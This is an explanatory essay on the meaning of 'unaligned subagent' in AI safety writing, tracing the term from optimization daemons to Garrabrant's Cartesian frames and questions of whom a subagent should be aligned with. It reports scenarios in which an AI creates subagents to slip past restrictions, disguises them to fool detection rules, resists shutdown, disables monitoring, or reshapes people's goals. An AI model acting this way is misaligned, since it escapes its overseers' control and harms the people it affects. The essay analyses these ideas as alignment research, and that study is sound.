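# What it means for a subagent to be unaligned

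## What the phrase says and what it leaves open

In writing on AI safety, an unaligned subagent is an agent that is part of a larger agent, or was made by one, and that pursues something other than what it should. Researchers have used this and similar phrases since about 2016, nearly always to warn that an AI system might go wrong because some part or product of it pursues its own goal, even if the system as a whole has the right one. Writers seldom define the phrase, and it depends on four words (agent, goal, optimization, alignment) that need explaining before the warning makes sense.

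### Agents, goals, optimization and alignment

An agent is a system, with or without a mind, that we can usefully describe as choosing actions to bring about outcomes it favours. AISafety.info's *What is a subagent?*, a page for newcomers, treats a corporation as an agent because it makes decisions and pursues goals, and treats its employees as subagents with goals of their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses "AI agent" only for an AI system that carries out complex tasks, uses tools and acts on its surroundings (for example, by delegating tasks to other agents) with little or no human oversight.

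(Economists use the word differently. For them an agent is somebody who acts on behalf of somebody else, the "principal". *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on whose goals AI systems should serve, uses both senses and has a footnote owning up to it. A subagent is often an agent in both senses at once, which doesn't help.)

A goal is an outcome an agent's choices aim at, and a subgoal is a narrower goal the agent pursues to help achieve a larger one.

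Optimization, at its simplest, means scoring a set of options and picking the one with the highest score. Mathematicians write this as arg max f(a), where a ranges over the options and f is the score. If three plans score 4, 7 and 5, optimization picks the plan that scored 7. Real problems have far too many options to list, so in practice optimization is a search. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of puzzles about agents that are part of the world they act on, count an algorithm as optimizing if one can naturally interpret it as doing "significant computational work" to find something that scores highly. They acknowledge that the word is ambiguous. The most important point for subagents is that a search may find something that itself searches. A company that can't solve a problem hires someone who can, and a program can do much the same. Demski and Garrabrant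 call this "passing the buck".

Alignment is a relation between two things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) start from this point in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. If x is aligned with y, they agree in some way, so anyone who uses the word should specify x and y. "Unaligned" (or "misaligned", which means the same here) means that this agreement is missing.

A firm may want to make money over the next ten years but pay its sales department by the signed contract. In most months, signing contracts also makes the firm money. In December, with a bonus in sight, the department signs up customers who will never pay. It has optimized for contracts and left the firm worse off, even if nobody there wishes the firm harm. *Aligned with Whom?* holds that successful delegation takes enough alignment between principal and agent, and enough discretion for the agent to do the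 job. The need for discretion makes this difficult, because taking away the department's freedom to choose customers would stop it from signing the wrong ones but would also leave it with few sales.

Suppose a charity asks an AI assistant to organise a conference for 200 people. The assistant starts a second agent and tells it to find the cheapest hall with 200 seats. The charity's goal is a good conference, and we hope the assistant's is too, but the second agent's goal is a low price. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the economists' framework to arrangements like this, because the party that delegates can't see how the other reaches its choices, and their goals may differ.

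### Where the phrase came from

The worry about unaligned subagents is older than the phrase. On December 31, 2003, Wei Dai wrote to SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology, to ask why human beings are not "faithful servants of our genes". Genes produced brains with desires that served reproduction, but people then invented birth control. Dai expected a superintelligence to get around its makers' constraints just as easily. Near the end, the message mentions a superintelligence made up of "multiple internal agents" and says its builders might restrict the channels between the agents to keep troublesome ideas from spreading. Dai reprinted the message much later as *My 2003 post on the evolutionary argument for AI*, and judged that it had mostly gone unnoticed and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, probably reinvented the idea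 around 2016.

A page on "optimization daemons" appeared at roughly the same time on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. (LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* gives the date as "probably in 2016".) Arbital's *Optimization daemons* argues that a system under enough optimization pressure can become an optimizer itself. Natural selection favoured DNA that built organisms good at copying it, and in one case the DNA came to specify a brain that could plan. Selection kept the brain because its goals at first correlated with reproduction. Then brains started to create and share ideas, their abilities increased sharply, and their goals no longer tracked reproduction reliably. Arbital calls an optimizer that arises like this a daemon of the process that produced it, so human beings are daemons of natural selection. In the machine version, an AI optimizes one of its internal systems so hard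 that a daemon arises there, takes over, and tries to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory.

Misalignment is not part of that definition. Arbital uses the word "daemon" "especially" for an optimizer that is powerful or misaligned with the previous system, so a daemon could be harmless. The word "subagent" appears only at the end of the page, in a list of four conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever there is optimization pressure. Three of them rule out daemons: the pressure is too weak to produce one, the range of possible solutions is too narrow to contain one, or the AI understands the problem well enough to avoid one. The other condition is about subagents. Unlike daemons, which arise inside a system by accident, the AI creates these on purpose, and it may do so only if they share all its goals and safety properties.

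In February 2017 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, joined the two ideas in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, which describes an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top, subagents with subgoals on the level below, their own subagents below them, and so on. The goal can get corrupted at every level, and a daemon here is a subagent whose goal was corrupted as it was passed down.

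The closest match to the phrase in a research agenda is in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), most of them then at the AI company DeepMind. They list ways in which an agent's incentives can differ from what its user intends, such as preventing its own shutdown or disabling its monitoring. One entry, "Creation of subagents", is a single sentence: an agent may better achieve its goals by creating other agents to help, and these are "potentially unaligned". The entry cites only the Arbital page, which fits loosely because Arbital's daemons arise in a system that has no use for them, whereas Leike and colleagues mean helpers that an agent recruits.

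*Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant first released in 2018 and revised substantially in August 2020, gave the idea its fullest treatment. In it, Alexei plays a video game from outside the game, so he never has to think about what he is made of. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Like everything else in that world, she is made of parts, and those parts can work against each other. While optimizing, Emmy may start up other optimizers as subroutines, intentionally or not, and these can cause problems if they get too powerful and are "unaligned with Emmy's goals". Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that wants to save the world and starts a subagent that only tries to make money. The subagent might propose plans that look like ordinary money-making but would destroy the world to make more money.

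By then the older vocabulary was falling out of use. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) called the talk of daemons potentially misleading and introduced "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. A mesa-optimizer is a whole model, and AISafety.info warns against confusing it with a subagent.

### Three things the phrase leaves unsaid

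The texts behind the phrase "unaligned subagent" leave open what makes something a subagent, whom it should be aligned with, and how large or what kind of difference makes it unaligned. People now use the phrase as if it had a settled meaning. Leike and colleagues gave the matter one line in a list, so it would be unfair to expect a definition from them.

AISafety.info uses "subagent" for a part of a larger agent, while Leike and colleagues use it for something an agent creates. Emmy's subroutines fit both definitions, but a subagent may fit only one. A firm's sales department is part of the firm, but an outside agency that the firm sets up to sell for it need not be. It is also unclear how agent-like a part must be to count as a subagent. Demski and Garrabrant sketch a design in which one subsystem seeks accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing, but they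 say that treating the two as separate agents with their own goals is "not particularly realistic". A commenter on Taylor's post observed that the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover, and thought it silly to call optical illusions daemons. It is similarly unclear when a group of agents makes up a larger agent. In *Hierarchical agency*, a dialogue about agents that consist of agents, Kulveit asks what separates a real composite agent from "just a bunch of agents hanging out together", and admits to having no satisfactory answer yet.

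Demski and Garrabrant say the subagent should be aligned with Emmy, but their story has no user, so they never have to choose between her and a user. Leike and colleagues don't say in their entry whom the subagent should be aligned with. The rest of their paper is about the user's intentions, so presumably they mean the user, in which case a subagent could perfectly serve the agent that made it and still be unaligned. On AISafety.info, the standard is alignment "with our values", whatever the larger agent's goals are. Arbital's standard for a daemon is the process that produced it, though the entry remarks in passing that the human escape from natural selection was wonderful for humans and not so great for the DNA. For AI in general, the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows alignment with developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on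 context.

The phrase leaves open how much a subagent's goals must differ before it counts as unaligned. Demski and Garrabrant want Emmy's subsystems weak, contained or "aligned fully", yet they also accept a subagent that cares only about stairs, so long as it cares about them as part of a house. Leike and colleagues ask only for agents that are "sufficiently aligned", and think that the tolerable degree of misalignment varies with the level of performance. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that if a misaligned agent is one with an undesirable goal, then a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned. Thorstad is criticizing the argument that misaligned AI would disempower humanity. Systems misaligned in this weak sense would be no surprise, but nothing catastrophic follows from them. The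 argument needs a much stronger kind of misalignment, such as an agent that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment. Someone warning about subagents can make the same mistake by showing that a subagent is unaligned in the weak sense and then drawing a conclusion that requires the strong one.

The phrase also leaves open what kind of difference counts as misalignment. As Thorstad notes, some writers locate misalignment in an agent's goals and others in its behaviour. Jha and colleagues describe one conception on which a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible, so even an honest mistake counts. On another, which they trace to fears of an AI takeover, a system is misaligned only if it optimizes for undesirable effects, which excludes honest mistakes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects to judging alignment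 by results, because treating every bad outcome as evidence of misalignment makes the word a catch-all for failure, and because it is unclear how long one should wait before judging the outcome. It proposes fixing the target in advance.

### One hall-finder, two verdicts

In a longer version of the charity example, with invented numbers, the assistant has now organised 100 conferences. Each time, the hall-finder returned the cheapest hall with 200 seats. In 97 cases the charity would have chosen the same hall. In the other three, wheelchair users couldn't get into the building. The assistant noticed the problem twice and had the hall-finder search again. It missed the problem once, and a guest who used a wheelchair went home.

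Ana and Ben have both read the log. Ana concludes that the assistant ran an unaligned subagent all 100 times, and she wants the assistant switched off before anyone gives it a bigger job. Ben says that it has never run an unaligned subagent, and that one slip in a hundred conferences is better than the charity's last organiser managed.

Ana and Ben have both read the log correctly. Ana calls anything a subagent if the assistant starts it and it chooses among options. She considers it unaligned if its goal differs at all from what the charity wants. Ben uses "subagent" only for things that make their own plans, so he considers the hall-finder a search tool. If pressed, he would call it unaligned only if it departed from what the assistant told it to do and somebody ended up worse off.

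Ben could change his answers one at a time. If he grants that the hall-finder is a subagent, his count stays at zero, because it did exactly what the assistant asked. If he then compares it with the charity's wishes, the count rises to one, for the conference with the guest who went home. If he also accepts that any difference in goal makes a subagent unaligned, the count rises to 100, and he agrees with Ana. The log hasn't changed, and a longer one wouldn't settle their disagreement, since Ana and Ben expect the same of the next hundred conferences.

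## What counts as a subagent

In September 2015 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *The subagent problem is really hard* that it is "almost impossible to define a subagent". An AI can often get round a restriction by making a helper that isn't bound by it, so its designers might want to forbid it to make subagents, or have it shut them down when it shuts itself down. They can't write either rule without defining "subagent". The post centres on a list of things Armstrong didn't know how to classify.

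### Armstrong's hard cases

It is often unclear whether something an AI creates or influences counts as a subagent. If an AI founds a corporation, it may have made one subagent, one for each employee, or none. The same question arises if it leaves a thousand pieces of code on different computers and they occasionally exchange messages, or if it hires someone or seduces them into doing what it wants. Armstrong also mentions a pile of rocks with water running through it, which might be conceptual art or a slow computer, since a computer only needs parts that affect each other in the right way, and water can do this. Another case is a meme, an infectious idea that spreads through the human population until everyone is working for it.

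These cases are hard for different reasons. It isn't clear whether the parts of the corporation, or of the scattered code, make up one agent. An employee is clearly an agent, but it may be unclear whose. The rocks may not be an agent at all, and it's hard to see how anyone could tell by looking. The meme reverses the usual relationship between agent and subagent, because the people existed first and seem more intelligent.

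In law, a subagent is someone whom an agent appoints, and the general rule is that an agent can't appoint one. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a paper on what the law of agency implies for AI, notes that in some common situations it is unclear whether a person is one party's agent, a subagent, an agent of several parties at once, or just someone who provides a service. It also asks whether the law should let an AI agent appoint human subagents, for example by paying crowdworkers to do what it can't do itself.

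### Importance, and then planning

Earlier in 2015, in *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong had tried to find agents without describing them. He proposed taking a snapshot of the world at the moment a superintelligent AI starts running, and defining the agent as the part of the snapshot that would be most valuable to know about, or to change, for someone who cares about the future. To make this more precise, he imagined a program whose only goal is to gain resources. It has the whole snapshot but can pass only a little of it on to a second copy of itself, which then has to act, so whatever it passes on is important.

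A new subagent would show up as a sudden shift in importance from one place to another. Armstrong thought the method could also distinguish a subagent that its maker still controls from one that has escaped the maker's control. If the maker is in control, changing the maker's goal would still have a large effect.

Armstrong also considered how an AI might fool the test by computing a number from the positions of all the atoms in the solar system and acting on the result, which would make every atom important. His answer was to imagine the same atoms without the AI. They would no longer matter, so their importance must have come from the AI. A commenter objected that the test defines powerful things, not agents. A meteor on course for Earth is about as important as anything in a snapshot can be. Armstrong had already conceded in the post that the method might pick out something that isn't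 an agent, but noted that it would have to be something that matters a lot. That may be good enough for someone watching out for catastrophes, but it's less useful for deciding what a subagent is, since most subagents aren't powerful.

Armstrong's best candidate, in the September post, at least deals with the meteor. He suggested that subagents are "reactive intelligences with planning abilities". A meteor heading for Earth will have enormous effects if nobody can plan, but a planner who wants it to miss will divert it, and it will then have very little effect. So one could look for subagents by looking for disturbances that should have large effects but don't.

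He then explained why a rule based on this would fail. An AI that has to obey the rule would program its subagents not to behave "reactively" in whatever way the rule specifies. If the test is about meteors, the subagent lets meteors through and does everything else as usual. Armstrong also objected that other agents could mislead the test. Suppose an alien on an asteroid will take over the solar system if, and only if, there is no subagent on Earth. The meteors would then be diverted only when there is no subagent, so anyone judging by the effects would conclude that there is a subagent when there isn't, and vice versa. The alien is far-fetched, but to rule it out we'd have to add "and no other agents either" to the definition, and we don't have a definition of an agent.

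Both objections are about rules, and they are much weaker against a definition meant only to describe subagents. The everyday meaning of "income" is clear enough for conversation, but people have a reason to look for gaps in it when their taxes depend on it. An AI similarly has a reason to look for gaps in a rule against subagents, and Armstrong wrote in 2016 that an imperfect definition merely gives it an excuse to make a subagent just outside the limits. A definition with a few gaps is still adequate for someone who only wants to understand a warning about unaligned subagents.

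A later formal definition comes close to what Armstrong meant by "reactive". *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or way of choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. If somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The paper applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished program generally isn't, because it has stopped adapting.

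This definition partly answers Armstrong's worry about disguise. If an AI programs a subagent to look unreactive, the AI would have programmed it differently in a different world, so the two together still count as an agent. But this only identifies the pair, and Armstrong needed a way to identify the subagent itself.

### Measuring how much a robot thinks

In January 2016 Armstrong tried another approach, which he called preliminary. Any subagent processes information and makes decisions, so perhaps one could measure how much it does of each.

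In one thought experiment, Clippy is an AI that wants to own a paperclip. The paperclip is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door permanently seals the others. An announcement will reveal where the paperclip is, but only after Clippy has fallen asleep. Before then, Clippy can program a simple robot that has a sound recorder. The robot has a 1% chance of getting the paperclip if it goes to a random door and a 100% chance if it processes the announcement. The difference suggests that a robot that processes the announcement is doing some of an agent's work.

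Armstrong then added a human guard who tries to keep the robot away from the doors. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while one with a giant cannon first has to find out where the guard is. A robot with neither has to bargain with, trick or seduce the guard, which takes far more information processing. Adding more guards and other agents could produce a scale that runs from a robot that carries out a prepared action, such as picking a door at random, to one that Clippy has moved into and controls completely.

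The robot may get the paperclip in all three cases, so its success rate shows how much it thinks only if we know what weapons it has. An AI that wanted its robot to score low would give it the bomb. A rule against high scores would therefore do little good, because it would encourage stupid, well-armed subagents. It's also unclear where on the scale a tool ends and a subagent begins. Armstrong himself thought the idea would probably fail "without something more".

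Kulveit uses a more relaxed test. A group is a superagent composed of subagents if it is useful to model both layers as agents, which means predicting what they will do by ascribing beliefs and goals to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. A corporation and its departments both pass this test. Its weakness is that people disagree about what is useful. One commenter on Kulveit's dialogue thought a single human mind is a poor example of a composite agent because anyone can describe it as several agents, but doing so isn't very useful.

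Another commenter sketched a stricter test, under which a system has intent only if some belief and some goal would make its actual choice the single best one. If two players each toss a coin to choose between heads and tails, each player passes, because each might believe that an opponent is trying to guess the move, which would make tossing a coin the best policy. The pair fails, because it has no opponent to outguess and a random mixture of outcomes can't be better than the best outcome in the mixture. If both players choose heads without tossing a coin, the pair passes too. So on this account, whether two agents make up a third depends on what they do.

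### Garrabrant's definition

A commenter on Armstrong's September post suggested that "agent" is a role rather than an identity. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, worked out a mathematical definition that fits this suggestion, in which a thing can be a subagent only of something else. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented the definition to philosophers.

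A Cartesian frame is a matrix, written C = (A, E, ·). Each row is an option a from the agent's set A, each column is a state e from the environment's set E (including what other agents do), and each entry a · e is the possible world that results. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who chooses a road but doesn't control the weather, with numbers for how much she likes each outcome.

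| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A frame is one way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment. People can divide the same world differently, so one agent can easily become many. For example, a football player's teammates are part of the player's environment but not part of the team's environment.

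C is a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, if C's agent is playing a game in which the thing at stake is what D's agent does. To put this in symbols, let D = (B, F, ⋆), so that B is the set of D's options. Then C ◁ D if there is a game Z = (A, X, ⋄) whose outcomes are options in B, and C is equivalent to the frame (A, X × F, •), where

a • (x, f) = (a ⋄ x) ⋆ f.

C's agent picks a and the rest of the game supplies x, which together determine D's option, a ⋄ x. D's environment then supplies f, and a world results. "Equivalent" means that the two matrices match, apart from labels, once we delete duplicate rows and columns, since options that always lead to the same results don't need to be counted separately.

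Garrabrant's standard example of a subagent is a football player on a team. To keep the matrices small, suppose the player can run left or right, the only teammate can pass left or right, and the opposing defence can cover left or right. The team has four options, one for each combination of run and pass, and faces two possible environments, so its matrix has four rows and two columns. The player has only two options but faces four environments, because the teammate's pass is now part of the player's environment. Both matrices contain the same eight worlds. The player's run and the teammate's pass together determine the team's play, so the player is a subagent of the team.

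Suppose the driver precommits to staying off the country road. Her new matrix is the old one without the bottom row. The game Z has only one column this time, because she alone chooses the road. By the definition, the driver after the commitment is a subagent of the driver before it. Garrabrant thinks it's best to treat being a team member and being bound by a promise as cases of one concept, partly because such a simple definition covers both.

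**Cake and pie.** Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob decide.

| | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses cake | cake | cake |
| Alice chooses pie | pie | pie |
| Alice lets Bob decide | cake | pie |

We can also treat Alice and Bob as a team. The team chooses cake or pie, so its matrix has two rows and one column. Alice is a subagent of the team, for the same reason as the football player. If Alice commits to not letting Bob decide, her matrix loses its third row and its two columns become identical. Deleting one of them leaves the team's matrix. The team is therefore equivalent to the committed Alice, who is a subagent of the original Alice. So Alice and the team are subagents of each other, even though their matrices are not equivalent.

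If C ◁ D, then C is a subagent of D, but D isn't necessarily the bigger of the two. Every agent is a subagent of itself, and Garrabrant proved that an agent that could pick any possible world outright would have every other agent as a subagent. Some results are closer to ordinary usage. If a personal assistant is a subagent of the sales department, and the sales department is a subagent of the corporation, then the assistant is a subagent of the corporation too, but needn't be a subagent of the finance department.

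An additive subagent, such as the committed driver, faces the same environment as the original agent but has fewer options. A multiplicative subagent, such as the football player, chooses only part of what the whole agent does, and the rest becomes part of its environment.

In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, Garrabrant proved that every case of C ◁ D combines an additive and a multiplicative step. For example, suppose some children are deciding between baseball and football, and they choose football. The group that plays football is an additive subagent of the undecided group, and Alice, one of the football players, is a multiplicative subagent of the group that plays football. Garrabrant says the two steps may feel less natural in other cases.

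### A definition without goals

Whether one agent is a subagent of another doesn't depend on what anybody wants. The numbers in the driver's matrix could be any labels for the worlds. If we subtract each number from ten, her favourite outcome becomes driving by the sea in the rain, but the committed driver is still a subagent of the uncommitted one. Similarly, Alice and Bob's matrices are the same whether they both like cake or disagree about it.

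So we can't tell from C ◁ D whether C is unaligned. Garrabrant and colleagues ask separately whether the subagents' values are aligned with the agent's, how much misaligned subagents would reduce the agent's chances of success, and which subagents it is most important to keep aligned. They don't answer these questions. Their framework doesn't yet include probabilities or a theory of utility (how much an agent values each outcome), although they expect utility to be fairly easy to add.

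Calling something an unaligned subagent therefore makes two claims, one about whose choices help decide whose and another about goals, and one can be right while the other is wrong. The driver shows why the claim about goals needs separate evidence. She and her subagent want exactly the same thing, but she is worse off because of what it can do. Suppose that rain, cloud and sun are equally likely. Before the commitment, her best road was worth 6. Afterwards, the seaside road is worth 4⅓ on average and the highway 5, so the best she can do is one point lower.

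What counts as a subagent under this definition also depends heavily on how we draw the frame. We can treat the atmosphere as an agent that can trap sunlight or let it escape, with the ice sheets as its environment. This frame is silly but mathematically valid. The same freedom makes it hard to decide whether something an agent has created is its subagent. Suppose a firm sets up an outside agency to sell for it. If we draw the frame around the firm alone, the agency's decisions are part of the environment, and the agency generally isn't a subagent of the firm. If we draw it around both, each is a subagent of the combination. Garrabrant recalls that early drafts of *Embedded Agency* used "subagent" in the titles of two different parts, one about an agent's subsystems and one about delegating to another agent, and the formal definition is just as broad.

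### Goals that the larger party can't set

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an entity, which sets goals, from a system, which the entity uses to achieve them. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably.

Their main example is a delivery company. The company is an entity, and its system includes its trucks and their drivers. The drivers set goals too, such as getting to the next stop on time, so they are sub-entities. The brakes are a subsystem. One can say they have a goal, but they didn't set it. A thermostat that keeps an office within two degrees of 20°C didn't set its goal either, because a person chose the temperature.

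The distinction matters when a goal needs to change. An entity may choose bad goals for its own subsystems, but it is free to replace those goals. Chin and colleagues write that the larger entity "cannot simply 'change' the goals of the sub-entity at will". The company can restrict what its drivers do, or offer them a bonus for reaching a delivery target, but it then has to hope that they'll choose what it wants.

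A sub-entity doesn't have to be conscious. Chin and colleagues count corporations, and even the field of mathematics, whose goals nobody formally set. They would also count an AI if its behaviour is sufficiently directed at goals. Since their definition of a sub-entity involves goals, they can define misalignment in the same terms. Two goals are misaligned if acting on one puts the other at risk, and irrelevant to each other if acting on one doesn't affect the other. A driver who wants to learn the guitar outside working hours isn't misaligned with the company, because the hobby doesn't affect the company's goals.

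The difficulty is in the words "at will". The company can give a driver a new route, and the driver will probably take it. In an ordinary sense the company has changed the driver's goal, and Chin and colleagues themselves write of the company setting a driver the sub-goal of delivering a truckload. But the company can't make the driver care about the delivery. This distinction is familiar in people, but it's much less clear that a program that does whatever its current instructions specify has anything beyond those instructions that could care.

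Whether something is a sub-entity also depends partly on what the larger party can do. If the company found a way to rewrite its drivers' wishes overnight, they would become subsystems even if they drove the same way as before. However, losing control of something isn't enough to make it a sub-entity. If the company lost the password to its thermostat, it could no longer set the temperature, but the thermostat still wouldn't set any goals.

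Subsystems can also be unsafe, because the agent that can change a subsystem's goal may not notice that the goal needs changing. The charity's assistant could give its hall-finder new instructions at any time, but it once failed to notice that it should, and a guest went home.

### The hard cases again

The three main definitions classify the items on Armstrong's list as follows. "Yes" under C ◁ D means that the item is a subagent of an agent whose choices it helps to make.

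| | Reactive planner | C ◁ D | Sub-entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | Yes | Yes, and its departments are subagents of it | Yes, if it belongs to something larger |
| Scattered code | If the pieces plan together | Yes, if the frame includes them | If it sets goals that its maker can't replace |
| Employee | Yes, even off duty | Yes, where the employee's choices are part of the firm's | Yes |
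| Rocks and water | Depends on what they compute | Up to whoever draws the frame | No, unless what they compute sets goals |
| Meme | Probably not, since it doesn't plan | Up to whoever draws the frame | Unclear |

Armstrong's candidate works best on the rocks. It excludes a pile of stones, however artistic, because the pile doesn't divert or plan anything. But it doesn't settle whose agent something is, which was the difficulty with the employee. Once someone has drawn the frames, Garrabrant's definition settles exactly whose choices help decide whose, whether the code is on one computer or a thousand. It can't rule out the rocks, though, because someone has to decide what the agents are before applying the mathematics.

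Chin and colleagues' distinction works best when applied to people. It also separates two cases that Armstrong mentioned together, the employee and the seduced human. An employee has goals that the employer can't replace. A person whom an AI has merely charmed probably also has goals that the AI can't replace. But if the AI can make someone want anything at all, that person has become a subsystem. This would be terrible for the person, but their goals would be no obstacle to the AI, because it could change them at will.

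Memes are still hard to classify. Chin and colleagues let an observer infer a group's goals from its behaviour, so a movement of people who share an idea could be an entity, with the people as its sub-entities. But they also require an entity to be an actor of some kind, and it's doubtful that an idea is one.

The two definitions support different sides of Ana and Ben's disagreement about the hall-finder. Choosing a hall is part of organising a conference, so if we count the hall-finder's choice as part of what the assistant does, the hall-finder is a subagent by Garrabrant's definition, as Ana thought. Chin and colleagues would call it a subsystem, roughly what Ben meant by a search tool, because the assistant can change the hall-finder's goal at will. Even if Ana and Ben agreed on a word, they would still have to decide whom the hall-finder should have been aligned with.

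## Unaligned with whom

The hall-finder always followed the assistant's instructions but didn't always choose the hall the charity wanted, so whether it was aligned depends on whether we mean aligned with the assistant or with the charity. Which party a writer means usually depends on how the subagent is related to the main agent.

### Parts, creations and trained models

The finished version of *Embedded Agency* separates two senses of "subagent" that its early drafts conflated. Demski and Garrabrant compare a part of an agent with the whole agent under the heading "subsystem alignment", and a new agent with the agent that made it under "robust delegation".

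A part needs a narrower goal that still serves the goal of the whole agent. If a house-building agent gave its entire goal to the part that designs the stairs, that part would be a second house-builder, and the problem would be no smaller than before. Demski and Garrabrant don't know how to give a part such a narrower goal. It is hard to ask a part to do something without also encouraging it to convince the rest of the agent that it has done it.

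A successor should be more capable than its creator and pursue all of the creator's goals, but the creator may be unable to say what those goals are. Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor to someone trying to help a toddler, who may want things that make no sense. A helper who asks questions in the right way can make the toddler seem to want almost anything. They add that the successor might be malicious, and that we don't even know what it would mean for it not to be.

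In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (2018), a blog version of that part of the survey, Garrabrant argued that making a successor and preserving one's own goals are the same problem. To an agent that is part of the world, its future self is just another part of the world. If so, when we compare a subagent with its creator, we have to specify the creator at a particular time. Suppose a firm sets up an agency to sell its diesel cars, and later decides to sell only electric ones. If the agency keeps promoting diesel cars, it is aligned with the firm as it was when it created the agency, but not with the firm as it is now.

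For a trained model, there are two obvious comparisons. Training searches for a model that scores well on an objective the programmers have written down, and this may not be quite what they wanted. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the gap between the model's own objective and the training objective the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intentions. (They say that such a model isn't a subagent, but anyone who calls it one still has to choose between these comparisons.)

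They imagine a program that gets a reward for reaching doors, in training mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or to look for anything red, and its training score would be the same. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the red-seeker goes to the red objects instead of the doors, so it is unaligned with the training objective. But suppose the programmers had wanted a program that finds red things, and had rewarded reaching doors only because all their doors were red. Then the red-seeker does what they wanted, and a program that reliably finds doors is unaligned with the programmers.

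Some developers publish their intentions, which makes the second comparison easier. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, its AI model, and acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to them. But Anthropic also lists "principals" whom Claude is supposed to help: the company, the operators who build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. Someone who calls Claude unaligned could mean that it departed from the document, or that it did something one of these principals didn't want.

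### Loyal and disloyal subagents

Warnings about unaligned subagents usually take it for granted that the main agent has good goals. Without that assumption, there are four cases.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, when an AI system's goals are consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, when they are consistent with society's, taking into account everyone the system affects. If we treat the operator as the main agent and the system as its subagent, the paper's examples cover three of the four cases.

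| | Subagent aligned with main agent | Subagent unaligned with main agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Main agent aligned with people** | A stair-designer that serves a good house-builder | Ted's résumé screener |
| **Main agent unaligned with people** | Mark's recommender | A fair loan system at an unscrupulous lender |

Ted wants to hire people without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data he uses to train a résumé screener. The screener still learns the old bias from names, addresses and schools. Society also wants hiring to be free of racial bias, so the screener is unaligned with both Ted and society.

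Mark builds a recommender to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. He finds out that it is making them more politically polarized, but he carries on. The recommender does its job within a harmful business. It meets the standard for a subagent in *Embedded Agency*, but it is unaligned by the standard of AISafety.info, which is whether a subagent is aligned with "our values".

In another version of the story, Mark is dismayed by the polarization. Korinek and Balwit then count this as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the recommender too narrow a goal. The recommender's code and effects could be identical in the two versions, so nobody could tell from the recommender alone whether it is aligned with Mark.

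The unscrupulous lender cares only about profit and would discriminate to increase it. Korinek and Balwit suggest that society could require such a firm's AI systems to be unbiased. A loan system that meets this requirement is disloyal to the lender and better for everyone else. This disloyalty is deliberate, but disloyalty can also help people by accident. A commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018) pointed out that companies have a chain of alignment from shareholders to managers to juniors, and that scheming middle managers with their own agendas are a common problem. If a company sells fake medicine and a middle manager spends the advertising budget on a bigger office, fewer people will buy the medicine, but the manager is no more ethical for it.

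If alignment means having exactly the same goal, three of the four cases determine whether the subagent is aligned with people. The subagent has a good goal if it shares the goal of a good main agent, but not if it departs from a good main agent's goal or shares a bad one's. A disloyal subagent of a harmful main agent may or may not have a good goal, though most goals that differ from a bad one aren't good either.

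This matters for research on keeping subagents aligned. If Demski and Garrabrant found a way to keep Emmy's subsystems fully aligned with her, it would presumably work just as well for an agent with terrible goals, whose plans might otherwise have failed because its subsystems conflicted.

### Human beings as unaligned products

Arbital counts human beings as daemons of natural selection. They are disloyal to it, but they turned out well, at least by human standards. Natural selection does not optimize for anyone's welfare, so humans belong in the bottom right of the table.

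According to Arbital, natural selection produced creatures more humane than itself, but this doesn't make it likely that an AI's daemons would be humane. The argument rests on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal. A daemon might therefore be clever enough to take over an AI and still want only more memory.

There are two other reasons not to take comfort from the example. First, humans are judging their own departure from what natural selection favored, and almost any daemon that could form an opinion would approve of its own departure. Second, the starting point was unusually bad because selection gave no weight to welfare, so a product with different goals was unlikely to make things much worse. An AI that shares its designers' goals is a much better starting point, and a daemon inside it could easily make things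 worse.

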